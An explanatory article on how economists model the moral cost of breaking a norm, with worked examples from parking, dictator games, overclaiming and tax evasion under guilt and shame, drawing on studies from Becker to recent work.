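# Moral costs in economic models of choice: how the cost of breaking a norm is modelled, measured and fitted into expected-utility theory

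## What a moral cost is and what it is added to

In economics, a moral cost is the utility a person loses by acting against a norm, apart from any outside penalty. Economists use the idea to explain why people give up money to do what they think they ought to do. For example, someone might hand in a wallet she could have kept unseen, or leave a tip in a restaurant she will never visit again. Economists add this cost as a term to an existing model of choice, and it makes little sense without that model.

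### Choice without a moral cost

The material payoff of an option is the money or goods a person gets from it, leaving out her feelings about how she got them. Utility is a number that economists assign to each option so that the one a person would choose has the highest number. It usually rises with the material payoff, but not always in proportion, since a second $1,000 tends to add less utility than the first.

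Most choices have uncertain results, and for these economists use expected utility. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. The person picks the option with the highest total. Take a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, and a person whose utility is the square root of the money. The toss gives her 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is also the utility of a certain $25. The toss pays $50 on average, yet she would swap it for any sure sum above $25, and economists call her risk-averse. A risk-neutral person, whose utility is simply the money, would hold out for $50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, and notes that classical economics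 often uses it as a theory of how they do decide. Models of moral cost mostly belong to the second kind.

Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay from 1968, applied the theory to law-breaking. A person commits an offence, Becker assumed, if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment and p the probability of conviction, the expected utility of offending is

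EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) recalled running late for a student's oral examination and having to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the chance of a ticket, the size of the fine and the price of the car park, and parked illegally.

Suppose the car park costs $10, the fine for parking illegally is $50, and wardens ticket one illegal car in ten. The expected fine is $5, so a risk-neutral driver can expect to save $5 by parking illegally. If the wardens never come, she saves the full $10. In the standard model, she breaks the rule whenever her expected saving is positive, and the rule matters to her only through the fine. Raising the fine to $500 and cutting the chance of a ticket to one in a hundred leaves the expected fine at $5, so the risk-neutral driver's choice doesn't change,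 but a risk-averse driver would find parking illegally less attractive than before.

Becker's version was slightly richer than this. The income Y in the formula is "monetary plus psychic", so it could already include a distaste for offending, and Becker listed a person's willingness to commit an illegal act among the things that determine how many offences he commits. Becker went further in the Nobel lecture, conceding that many people pass up profitable crimes that nobody would detect, although police and jails would be unnecessary if everyone always did so. The standard model therefore had room for moral restraint from early on, but as a leftover, with little explanation of what makes it large or small.

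### What counts as a norm

The word "norm" covers several things that can conflict. An injunctive norm is a shared view of what one ought or ought not to do. A descriptive norm is what people usually do. A personal norm is what an individual thinks right, whatever others think. For example, a driver finds an advertising leaflet on her windscreen and wants to get rid of it. Most people disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm is against dropping it. If leaflets already cover the ground, the descriptive norm favours dropping it. She may also privately think that clearing up is the advertiser's job, in which case her personal norm permits dropping it.

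Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, tested almost exactly this case. They covered the floor of a hospital's parking garage with litter at some times and cleaned it at others, left a handbill on every car, and watched what 139 visitors did when they returned. 41% dropped the handbill on the dirty floor and 11% on the clean floor, though the general disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both conditions. The gap was wider when an accomplice of the experimenters drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor (54% against 6%) than when the accomplice merely walked past (32% against 14%).

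Another possible explanation for these figures is that one more handbill does less damage on a dirty floor. Cialdini and colleagues replied that, if damage were the reason, seeing someone litter a clean floor should make people more likely to litter. Littering on the clean floor instead fell from 14% to 6%, but the drop was too small to be statistically reliable, so it weakens the damage explanation without ruling it out.

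On their account, a descriptive norm works largely as information: if everyone does something, it is probably sensible. A person who departs from the norm may be making a mistake, but she hasn't necessarily done anything to feel bad about. Moral costs attach more naturally to injunctive and personal norms, which differ in who enforces them. Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, describe social norms (they mean injunctive ones) as resting on other people's expectations and on outside sanctions, or the threat of them. Breaking a personal norm brings punishment from within, such as guilt. Their utility function has a separate term for each kind of norm, alongside the term for money.

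In *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989), Jon Elster argued that norms are shared, and that they are sustained partly by other people's approval and disapproval and partly by the guilt and shame a person feels at the thought of breaking them. If a moral cost includes shame as well as guilt, it can depend on who is watching, because shame, unlike guilt, usually involves a real or imagined witness.

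### Adding the moral term

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, put the cost into a very general form, for which they claimed no originality. A person's utility from an action is the value of its effect on her wealth plus a moral term:

U(a, v, n, s) = W(a, v) + M(a, v, n, s)

Here a is the action, v is the stakes (the money involved), and W is the utility of the material payoff. M is a moral cost if negative and a moral benefit if positive, as with the tip, where the diner loses money but gains something from having done the right thing.

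Levitt and List let the moral term, M, depend on three features of the situation. The first is the harm the action does to other people, which makes M worse and which they assume grows with the stakes. The second is n, the strength of the norms and laws against the action. They suggest that illegality alone may add to the moral cost, as with smoking in a restaurant. The third is s, scrutiny. The moral cost is higher when people act in front of their children, on television or while an experimenter is watching. M therefore includes both what Elster calls guilt and what he calls shame, which later models try to separate.

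When a choice has no moral side, such as one between a stock fund and a bond fund, M drops out and the model reduces to the standard one. When it does have a moral side, the person weighs the moral cost against the money. In the parking example, if no warden ever comes, the driver gains $10 by parking illegally. If breaking the rule carries a moral cost worth $6 to her, she is still $4 better off on the street and parks there. If the moral cost is worth $12, parking on the street leaves her $2 worse off, so she pays for the car park even though nobody would have caught her.

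"Worth $6" means that $6 is the smallest payment for which she would break the norm or, strictly, the payment that makes her indifferent between breaking it and keeping it. An observer cannot see this figure directly. From a single choice he learns only whether it is above or below $10, but he can find it by varying the price of the car park and noting the price at which she switches.

The money value of a moral cost depends on both its strength and the value of a dollar to the person. Suppose utility is again the square root of wealth, and breaking some rule lowers everyone's utility by exactly one unit. A person with $100 has a utility of 10 and needs to reach 11 to be compensated. That requires $121 in wealth, so her price is $21. A person with $400 has a utility of 20 and needs to reach 21, which requires $441, so her price is $41. The richer person's price is about twice as high, even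 though the moral cost is the same for both. When the sums are small relative to a person's wealth, the curvature of the utility function hardly matters, and economists usually treat utility as money.

Higher stakes raise both the monetary gain from a wrong and its moral cost. People forgive shoplifting, for example, more readily than the embezzlement of millions. Levitt and List expect the gain will typically outweigh the moral cost as the stakes rise, though they allow that it may not, and the experiments they review give this only partial support. In one, people shared a sum with a stranger, and raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of it, although the gift still rose in dollars from $4 to $20. Another experiment found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

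The general form is weak because it rules out so little. Whatever a person does, some M makes it her best choice. To make a prediction that could fail, an economist has to fix the shape of M beforehand or measure the norm separately from the behaviour.

### Penalties, altruism and prohibitions

A fine can also deter the driver from parking on the street, and Becker expressed prison in money too, as lost earnings plus the value a person places on lost freedom and consumption. But a penalty falls only on people the authorities catch, while a driver with a $6 moral cost bears it whether or not a warden comes. If the expected fine of $5 is restored, she faces a total cost of $11 against a gain of $10, so she uses the car park. Neither the fine nor the moral cost would have been enough alone. If the city then withdraws the wardens, only the $6 moral cost remains, and she parks on the street again.

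Altruism is harder to tell apart from a moral cost. In the simplest model, which Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, trace to the economist John Ledyard, a person's utility is her own payoff plus a weight α times the payoffs of others. Let her have the chance to take $10 in a way that costs a stranger $20. With α = 0.6 she counts the stranger's loss as $12 and refuses. A person who cares nothing for the stranger's payoff but bears a moral cost of $12 for taking also refuses, and their choices look identical. The difference appears when breaking the rule hurts no one. The altruist now takes the $10, and the second person still declines, provided that her cost comes from the rule itself. (In Levitt and List's form some of it may come from the harm, which blurs the line.)

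*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Each participant, alone and anonymous, moved a circle across a screen past a red light. Participants began with 20 units of money and lost one every second. They were told that the rule was to wait for green, but breaking it carried no penalty, and no one else gained or lost. Of nearly 5,000 participants, 70% waited. In a version that first checked whether people understood that waiting cost them money, 58% did, so some of the obedience in the first version may have been inattention. A majority still paid to follow an arbitrary rule, and neither a penalty nor concern for others' payoffs can explain why. Guilt at breaking a rule could explain it, and so could a wish to do what others would expect, which Gächter and colleagues treat as a separate motive.

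An absolute prohibition differs from a moral cost because the person who holds it does not weigh it against the $10 or any other sum. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that apply categorically, even where judging case by case could give a better result. A model can represent such a rule as an infinite moral cost or by removing the forbidden option from the person's list, and some theorists think norms in general are closer to the second. Someone who turns down $10, then $100, then $1,000 may hold an absolute prohibition or may have a moral cost above $1,000, so behaviour alone does not always distinguish the two.

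### The dictator game

Much of the evidence on moral costs comes from the dictator game. The experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum such as $10, and the dictator decides how much of it, if any, to pass to a second person, the recipient. Since the recipient cannot refuse or retaliate, a dictator who cares only about her material payoff keeps everything.

Levitt and List report that more than 60% of dictators typically pass something on, and that the average gift is about a fifth of the sum. Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators in which the average was higher, at 30.8%. All of these dictators had correctly answered a question about which choice would earn them most, so confusion is a poor explanation for their giving. Gifts also tend to cluster at nothing and at exactly half.

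A moral cost that differs between people can produce both peaks. In a simplified game, a dictator either keeps all $10 or splits it equally, and keeping it all breaks a norm of equal sharing. A dictator with a moral cost of $6 values keeping everything at 10 − 6 = $4, which is less than the $5 she gets from splitting, so she splits. A dictator with a moral cost of $4 values keeping everything at $6, so she keeps it.

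But altruism and the wish to look generous also predict giving. Levitt and List report an experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in which 22 of 48 dictators gave at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions. When even the experimenters could not know who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. That is a large effect of scrutiny, although Levitt and List note that other experiments cast doubt on it.

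In John List's variant of the dictator game, the dictator had $10, the recipient had $5, and the dictator could give the recipient up to $5. About 70% gave something, and gifts peaked at $2.50. List then let other dictators take $1 from the recipient instead. Only 20% took it, but the peak at $2.50 vanished and the most common choice was to give nothing. Each of these two choices, giving $2.50 and giving nothing, leads to the same payoffs in both versions, so altruism modelled as a fixed weight on the recipient's payoff cannot explain the shift between them. A moral cost can explain it if giving nothing breaches the norm less when taking is possible, and people asked to judge the two situations do rate it that way.

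## Choosing the form of the cost

The driver either breaks the parking rule or keeps it, so a single number, $6 or $12, describes her moral cost. Most wrongs, however, vary in size. Someone who pads an expense claim can add a dollar or a hundred, and an economist who wants to predict how much she adds must specify how the moral cost grows with the amount. Economists have proposed several forms for this cost, and they give different predictions even in simple cases.

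Suppose a person can overclaim any number of units, x, from 0 to 10. Each unit pays $1, nobody will check, and her utility is the money minus the moral cost.

### Fixed, proportional and squared costs

With a fixed cost F, she loses the same utility however much she overclaims:

U = x − F if x > 0, and U = 0 if x = 0

If F is 6, overclaiming one unit leaves her $5 worse off than honesty, and overclaiming all 10 leaves her $4 better off. The cost doesn't grow with the size of the lie, so if she overclaims at all, she overclaims all 10. A person with a fixed cost of 12 doesn't overclaim, and no value of F makes anyone overclaim by 5. This form suits rules that treat small and large lies as equally serious violations.

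A proportional cost charges her for each unit:

U = x − kx

If k is 1.2, each unit brings in $1 and costs her $1.20, so she claims nothing. If k is 0.8, she claims all 10. This form also predicts all or nothing, because the gain and the cost are the same for every unit.

A squared cost starts gently and then steepens:

U = x − cx²

If c is 0.1, the first unit costs her 10 cents, but the cost of adding a little more rises steadily and reaches $1 per unit at x = 5. She stops there, with a gain of $5 and a moral cost of $2.50. This form describes people who allow themselves small liberties. It is common in research on conformity. Alger (2025) notes in *Norms and norm change* that economists in that field usually measure the distance from what other people do on average, not from a moral rule.

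If the pay doubles to $2 a unit, the prediction depends on whether the moral cost is calculated from the units claimed or the dollars gained. This made no difference at $1 a unit, because the two numbers were equal.

| Moral cost | Units claimed at $1 each | Units claimed at $2 each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for any overclaim | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 per unit | 0 | 10 |
| 1.2 per dollar | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 × units squared | 5 | 10 |
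| 0.1 × dollars squared | 5 | 2.5 |

The person in the last row claims fewer units at the higher rate because she stops at $5 of dishonest money whatever the rate, which takes only 2.5 units at $2 each. The first row shows only one person with a fixed cost. Another person, with a fixed cost of 12, claims nothing at $1 a unit and everything at $2. Under a fixed cost, then, a higher rate increases the number of people who cheat but not the number of units each cheat claims.

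### A test of the fixed cost

Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, compared a fixed cost with one that varied with the payoff. They had 32 people play a cheating game in a brain scanner. On each trial, a participant saw the result of a die roll, then chose whether to report that result or a false one, each shown on a die. The false report always paid €2 to €10 more. The first block had 50 of these choices. Two later blocks each alternated 50 choices with 50 predictions of what members of a group had reported. One group cheated 88% of the time and the other 22%. Participants thought the groups were real people, but both were computer simulations.

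Call the pay for the false report π_C and the pay for the true one π_H. The two candidates for the value of cheating, relative to honesty, were

fixed cost: α(π_C − π_H) − F

variable cost: α(π_C − π_H) − kπ_C

where α is the weight on money. The variable cost depends on the whole payoff from cheating and not on the extra money it brings. There is a good reason for this. A cost strictly proportional to the extra money would only shrink α, and nobody could separate the two from choices like these.

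The fixed cost fitted best across all three blocks. Benistant and colleagues estimated a 0.999 probability that it was the most common of the candidate forms among people like their participants. With their average estimates (0.235 for α and 0.727 for F), a typical participant would be indifferent between cheating and honesty at a gain of about €3.10.

The result has limited scope. Each trial offered one lie at one price, so participants could not choose a smaller lie, and neither formula let the cost depend on how far the false number was from the true one. The comparison used data from 28 people, after the exclusion of one who disbelieved the set-up and three whose choices never varied in the first block. The variable cost better fitted the behaviour of the two pilot players on whom the simulated groups were modelled. In simulated data, the method could distinguish the two forms but recovered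 some individual parameters poorly, so the €3.10 is a rough estimate.

It is also unclear how much of this cost was moral. Ten of 31 participants said afterwards that cheating in the game was never immoral. Many suspected that someone was observing their decisions (the average answer was 3.39 on a scale where 5 meant complete belief), so some of F may be discomfort at being watched.

### Graded ratings

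Another approach takes the shape of the cost from people's judgements of how bad each act is. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, in work published in 2013, wrote utility as

U(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the material payoff of action a, and V is the value of that payoff to the person. N(a) is the appropriateness rating, a number from −1 to 1 that researchers obtain by asking people how socially appropriate the action is. The weight γ is the person's norm sensitivity.

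Suppose people rate an honest claim at 1, overclaiming five units at 0.2 and overclaiming ten at −1, with the ratings falling in a straight line between these points. At $1 a unit, a person who gives the ratings a weight of γ = 5 gets a utility of 5 from honesty, 5 + 1 = 6 from overclaiming five units and 10 − 5 = 5 from overclaiming ten, so she overclaims five. Someone with γ = 2 overclaims ten, and someone with γ = 10 claims honestly. The same ratings can therefore account for honesty, partial cheating and full cheating. The main advantage is that the ratings are collected separately from the choices the economist wants to explain, so he can't simply pick whatever cost fits the behaviour.

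The fixed scale creates a problem when the stakes change. Since ratings run only from −1 to 1, the worst possible act costs at most 2γ more than the best. For the person with γ = 5 that is $10, so she would commit any wrong for $11. Juan-Bartroli (2025) points out in *On Injunctive Norms* that with such a scale even small increases in the stakes would make people entirely selfish, and avoids this by rescaling the money as well as the ratings. If utility is linear in money, doubling every payoff then leaves choices unchanged. In the $10 and $100 dictator games that Levitt and List review, dictators gave a smaller share of the larger sum but did not become entirely selfish, which falls between what the two versions predict.

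### When others break the norm too

In all these forms the cost depends only on the person's own act. Akerlof (1980), in *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence*, studied customs whose breach damages a person's reputation. Such a custom can persist even though following it disadvantages the individual. Akerlof's example is a "fair" wage that employers keep paying although a lower one would clear the market, so some people stay unemployed. Akerlof found that models of this kind have several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour from which nobody gains by being the only one to deviate. A loss of reputation is not a moral cost in the strict sense, because it is partly an outside penalty.

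López-Pérez (2008), in *Aversion to norm-breaking*, moved the dependence on others inside the person. Someone who has internalised a norm and breaks it gets

U = x − γr

where x is her material payoff and r is the number of players who kept to the norm. The justification is that breaking a norm triggers shame, and that shame is stronger when one compares badly with others.

Suppose five colleagues can each overclaim $10, and all have γ = 3. If the other four are honest, overclaiming costs a colleague 12, so she stays honest. If only three of the others are honest, it costs her 9, so she overclaims. It is therefore stable for everyone to be honest, but also for everyone to cheat, because the moral cost is then zero. If a selfish person who always overclaims replaces one colleague, each of the other four has at most three honest companions, so they all overclaim. Under a fixed cost of 12, they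 would have stayed honest.

A recent version, in La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026), in *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, makes the utility of following a practice

U = δ + sQ + z

with δ its intrinsic value, Q the share of people who follow it, s the strength of the social return and z a term for individual differences. Using household surveys from Sierra Leone and Nigeria on female genital cutting, child marriage and polygyny, they found significant social returns in every specification. They also show that the social term can be a penalty on people who don't conform or a reward for those who do, with the same predictions either way. An economist who reads s as the cost of breaking the norm is making an assumption that the choices cannot confirm.

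The later blocks of the die-roll experiment test the same idea on a small scale. Participants cheated in 55.3% of their own choices at first, in 69.6% while predicting the dishonest group and in 60% while predicting the honest one, which was not reliably different from the initial rate. The model that fitted best left F unchanged and added a bonus for cheating that grew with the participant's estimate of how likely others were to cheat. On the average estimates, predicting the dishonest group lowered the gain at which a participant was indifferent from about €3.10 to about €1.30. Predicting the honest group did not have a matching opposite effect. If that pattern is general, a cost that rises and falls evenly with the number of people who comply is too simple.

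*Norms and Emotions* (Saruya and Yagasaki, 2025) models a person's reference point as depending on both what she thinks people admire and what she thinks they usually do. She feels pride when she exceeds it and shame when she falls short of it.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

All these forms need someone to say what the norm is. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, in an article of 2013, proposed preferences from which a norm can be derived. They called them *homo moralis*:

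U = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

The first payoff, π(x, y), is what the person gets from doing x when the other person does y. The second, π(x, x), is what she would get if the other person did x too. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. The second term is a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only on a principle one could will to be a universal law.

Suppose ten colleagues claim from a common fund, and every dollar overclaimed costs the group $1.50, shared equally. If only one colleague overclaims a dollar, she gains $1 and loses 15 cents, so she is 85 cents better off. If all ten did it, each would gain $1 and lose $1.50, ending 50 cents worse off. If she gives weight κ to the second outcome and 1 − κ to the first, she overclaims when 0.85(1 − κ) is greater than 0.5κ, or when κ is below about 0.63. If an outside insurer bears the loss instead, universal overclaiming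 makes every colleague richer, so the moral cost disappears unless the economist counts the insurer among "everyone".

For the same reason, Kantian preferences over money do not easily explain why people follow arbitrary rules. In the red-light experiment of Gächter and colleagues, every participant would have earned more if everyone had crossed on red. These preferences therefore predict crossing, but most participants waited.

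Juan-Bartroli shows that *homo moralis* preferences are equivalent to the ratings formula, with π(x, x) supplying the ratings and γ equal to κ/(1 − κ). An economist can therefore calculate the ratings from the payoffs and compare them with the ratings people give. In a $10 dictator game, a person who might equally have been the dictator or the recipient rates a gift of g at

½v(10 − g) + ½v(g)

before rescaling, where v is the utility of money. If v is the square root, an equal split comes out at 1, giving nothing at −1, and giving $2 and giving $8 both at 0.65. Real ratings are lopsided. Ellingsen and Mohlin (2022), in *A Model of Social Duties*, collected them from Americans online, and on a scale from −1 to 1 their answers average about −0.35 for giving $2 and 0.29 for giving $8.

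Juan-Bartroli also had 203 people in Toulouse rate the actions in seven games. The calculated ratings picked out the right action in all three games with only two actions, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. They failed in a game where each euro paid into a common account returned 20 cents to each of four members. If everyone paid in, a fifth of the money would be lost, yet participants rated larger contributions as more appropriate. Adding a concern for other people's payoffs to the ratings corrects both failures, but it adds another parameter to choose.

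Alger uses the Kantian calculation to explain how norms change. Suppose ten neighbours can each pay $5 for something that gives all ten of them $1. If everyone paid, each would be $5 better off, so a neighbour's personal norm is to pay. Her moral cost of not paying is γ × $5, proportional to the $5 she would lose if everyone refused. If the benefit were only 40 cents each, universal payment would leave everyone $1 worse off, and the norm would be not to pay. Alger's own example is solar panels. The first ones took so much energy to make that installing them did no good, while recent ones are about five times as efficient.

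In this model people also dislike sacrificing more or less than others. If both dislikes have a weight of 0.4, a neighbour with γ = 0.6 pays only if at least seven of the other nine do, and one with γ = 1.3 pays even if nobody else does. The first neighbour's moral cost is constant, and her choice depends on how many others pay only because she compares her sacrifice with theirs. Her behaviour could be mistaken for that of someone whose moral cost depends on how many others comply, as in López-Pérez's model.

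*A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2021) offers an alternative to the Kantian derivation. It ranks outcomes by the players' total dissatisfaction, which depends on how much more each could have had under the other outcomes. Both theories favour the equal split in the ordinary dictator game, but they differ when the dictator has $10 and can give at most $5. Juan-Bartroli calculated that the most appropriate gift is then $2.50 under Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's rule and still $5 under the Kantian one, and knew of no experiment that had tested this case.

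### Half measures and other signs of a wrong form

López-Pérez's model also shows how predictions can reveal that the form of the cost is wrong. In the dictator game the norm is to split the sum equally. The recipient makes no choice and so counts as having kept to the norm, which makes r equal to 1 and the cost of any unequal division γ. The model therefore predicts that dictators who may give any part of $10 will behave like those in the simplified game, who could only split the money equally or keep it all, so none will give $2 or $3.

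In the experiments López-Pérez summarises, 35–40% of dictators give nothing and the average gift is about a quarter of the sum. The model predicts that dictators give either nothing or half. If 40% gave nothing and everyone else gave half, the average would be 30%, which is somewhat too high. The model fits the spread of gifts less well, as López-Pérez concedes, because gifts are scattered between nothing and half. An economist could treat these intermediate gifts as mistakes, but mistakes should sometimes produce gifts above half too, and those are very rare.

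Ellingsen and Mohlin get gifts in between by putting a kink in the cost. They distinguish an obligation to give the recipient what he is entitled to from a softer responsibility to bring about the best result for both, which here is the equal split. If g is the gift and e the recipient's entitlement, their utility function for the $10 game amounts to

U = (10 − g) − γ[max(0, e − g) + k|10 − 2g|]

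where k is the weight on the softer duty. Let e be $3 and k be ¼. Up to $3, each extra dollar given lowers the moral cost by 1.5γ, because it serves both duties. From $3 to $5 it serves only the second and lowers the cost by 0.5γ. A dictator with γ below ⅔ therefore gives nothing, one with γ between ⅔ and 2 gives exactly $3, and one with γ above 2 gives $5.

This would still produce only three sizes of gift if everyone agreed on how much the recipient is entitled to, but people disagree. From their ratings, Ellingsen and Mohlin infer that 23% of people think the recipient is entitled to $5, 26% to $4, 14% to $3, 6% to $2 and 11% to $1, while 18% think he is entitled to nothing. Up to 57% of gifts could then lie strictly between nothing and half. This is an upper limit, so it shows only that the model can accommodate the spread of gifts. An earlier experiment that they cite suggests that the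 disagreement is real. Two recipients each got 20 of a dictator's 120 Swedish kronor. One sent back a message that began "You greedy bastard", while the other thanked the dictator for a generous choice.

A squared cost also predicts that people will break a norm only in part, so this behaviour could come from either a squared or a kinked cost. A small change in pay helps to distinguish the two. In the overclaiming example, a person who feels entitled to the first three units and bears a cost of 1.5 for each further unit claims three at $1 a unit and still claims three at $1.20. The person with a cost of 0.1x² goes from five units to six. Choices that stay bunched at one point as pay changes suggest a kink, while choices that shift with pay suggest a curve. Neither pattern proves that the cost is moral, because someone who merely wants to look honest may also stop short of the maximum.

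Take-it-or-leave-it offers are another way to tell the forms apart. A person with a fixed moral cost of $6 refuses a dishonest $4 and accepts a dishonest $8. A person whose cost is 0.1 times the square of the dollars accepts any sum below $10 and refuses any sum above it. If an economist who assumes fixed costs offers the second person $4, she takes it, and he concludes that her moral cost is below $4 and that she would also take $20. She would refuse the $20, because her moral cost would then be $40.

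## Placing the cost in a decision under risk: tax evasion

Tax evasion is among the oldest applications of moral costs in economics. Unlike the padded expense claim, which nobody would check, evasion may be discovered. An economist therefore has to decide whether the moral cost arises when the person breaks the rule or only when someone finds out.

### The evasion gamble

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's reasoning about crime to a taxpayer who chooses how much of her income to declare. Let Y be her income, D the part she declares, t the tax rate and p the probability of an audit. If auditors find undeclared income, she pays f on each dollar of it, which covers the tax and a fine. Her expected utility is

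EU = (1 − p)U(Y − tD) + pU(Y − tD − f(Y − D))

Take a decorator who earns $100, including $20 in cash from a private job, and pays tax at 30%. If she declares everything, she keeps $70. If she hides the cash, she saves $6 and keeps $76. But there is a 5% chance that the tax office audits her, and then she pays the missing $6 plus a fine of another $6. That leaves her with $64, which is $6 less than an honest taxpayer has. Her expected gain from evasion is

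0.95 × $6 − 0.05 × $6 = $5.40

or 27 cents for each hidden dollar.

A risk-neutral decorator hides the cash. A risk-averse one may hide less, but she still hides some whenever t is greater than pf, because the first few hidden dollars bring a gain on average and almost no risk. In practice the odds can be even better for the evader. *“Optimal Honesty” in the Context of Fiscal Crimes* (Barile, Cullis and Jones, 2024) cites an American audit rate of 1.7% in 1995 and a civil penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax. Even if every audit had uncovered the evasion, each dollar of evaded tax would have cost the evader about 2 cents on average.

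The model therefore predicts that nearly everyone evades, yet most people seem to declare honestly. Extreme risk aversion could explain this. *Crime, Punishment and Social Norms* (Weibull and Villa, 2005) cites a calculation that the original model needs a relative risk aversion of about 30 to match compliance in the United States and Switzerland. Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person dislikes risks to a given share of her wealth. At a value of 1, she would pay about 0.5% of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that adds or removes a tenth of it. At 30, she would pay almost 8%, which is hard to reconcile with the risks people take elsewhere. Many economists have concluded that the model lacks a moral cost.

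### Guilt for the act and shame on discovery

Allingham and Sandmo considered one such cost, a loss of reputation that falls only on evaders whom the authorities expose. In models of this kind, an evader bears guilt G whenever she evades, but shame S only if she is discovered. Guilt therefore lowers her expected utility by G, and shame lowers it by pS, where p is the probability of discovery.

Suppose for now that the decorator's utility is simply money. Guilt deters her if it is worth more than $5.40. Shame reaches her only one time in twenty, so it has to be worth more than $5.40 ÷ 0.05 = $108, which exceeds her whole income. The two thresholds respond very differently to the chance of an audit:

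| Chance of an audit | Guilt needed to deter her | Shame needed to deter her |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.76 | $288 |
| 5% | $5.40 | $108 |
| 10% | $4.80 | $48 |
| 25% | $3.00 | $12 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 |

Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% cuts the guilt needed by about a tenth and the shame needed by more than half. The effects differ because an audit can bring shame as well as a fine, whereas an evader feels guilt even if never caught. The last row shows that, with enforcement alone, the tax office would have to catch half of all evaders. In *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025) treat both emotions as substitutes for spending on enforcement, though ones with a social cost of their own.

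Economists disagree about whether guilt or shame matters more in deterring tax evasion. Weibull and Villa suspect that it is shame, since convictions for evasion easily become public. Eisenhauer (2006), in *The Shadow Price of Morality*, points out that the tax office can audit and fine an evader without her friends or neighbours learning of it. He also cites a study by Harold Grasmick and Robert Bursik in which the fear of disgrace did not significantly deter tax evasion, though it mattered for other offences. Where audits are rare, guilt also deters more than equally strong shame. At an audit rate of 1.7%, shame has to be almost 60 times as strong as guilt to deter the same person.

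In a third arrangement, modelled by Brian Erard and Jonathan Feinstein in 1994, evaders feel guilt only if they escape detection and shame only if they are caught. Eisenhauer objects that remorse doesn't end with detection. Paying a fine might relieve some people's guilt, but when audits are rare, whether guilt ends on discovery makes little difference to the prediction. If it does, guilt would have to exceed $5.68 to deter the decorator, instead of $5.40.

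### When evasion weakens the norm

Weibull and Villa put guilt and shame into one expression and let both fade as offending spreads. In their model a person breaks the law if her expected gain in utility from doing so is greater than

(α + βp)v(x)

Here α is her guilt and β is her shame, which counts only if the authorities catch and convict her, and p is the probability that they do. The function v(x) is the strength of the norm when a share x of the population offends, and it falls or stays the same as x grows. As in López-Pérez's model, honesty and dishonesty can each sustain themselves. Adding risk shows how a small change in enforcement can move a society from one to the other.

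Suppose a town has many identical decorators. Each would feel guilt worth $5.50 if nobody else evaded, falling to $4 if everyone did. With audits at 5%, the expected gain from evading is $5.40, so if nobody is evading, nobody starts. The tax office then cuts audits to 4%. The gain rises to $5.52, the decorators start to hide their cash, and their guilt falls to $4. Restoring the 5% rate doesn't stop the evasion, because the gain of $5.40 now exceeds the guilt. The office would have to audit more than one decorator in six to get the gain below $4.

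In Weibull and Villa's own example, people differ in how much shame they would feel, so evasion changes more gradually at first. As the government lowers the penalty, the share of evaders climbs to about 45%, then jumps to nearly everyone once the penalty drops below 7% of a convicted evader's remaining income. Raising the penalty again barely reduces evasion until it reaches 30%. Without the norm, everyone would evade at any penalty below about 35%. Weibull and Villa chose these parameters for illustration, including a 50% chance of conviction, which is far higher than any tax office achieves. The example therefore shows that such jumps are possible, but not how common they are.

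### Inside or outside the utility function

So far the moral cost has been a separate item, which the decorator subtracts after working out the utility of her money. An economist can also subtract it from her income first and then take the utility of what remains:

outside: EU = (1 − p)U(x₁) + pU(x₀) − G

inside: EU = (1 − p)U(x₁ − g) + pU(x₀ − g)

where x₁ is her income if she escapes an audit and x₀ her income if she doesn't. G is in units of utility and g in dollars. If utility is money, the two are the same. They differ once she is risk-averse.

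Let utility be the square root of income. Honesty gives the decorator a utility of √70 = 8.367, and evasion gives her an expected utility of 0.95√76 + 0.05√64 = 8.682. If guilt is subtracted from utility, outside the function, it deters her when it exceeds the difference, 0.315 units. If guilt is subtracted from income, inside the function, it deters her when it exceeds $5.37, only 3 cents less than when she was risk-neutral. Risk aversion barely lowers the guilt needed to deter her, because the gamble is small compared with her income and she feels the guilt whatever the outcome.

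When shame is inside the utility function, it comes on top of the fine, in the outcome where she is already poorest. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to losses there, so shame worth about $61 deters her, whereas the risk-neutral decorator needed $108. But shame inside the function can't take more than the money she has left, and that may not be enough to deter her. With a 2% audit rate and square-root utility, she would still evade if shame cost her the entire $64 she had left. Shame outside the function has no such limit, because it can be any number of units of utility.

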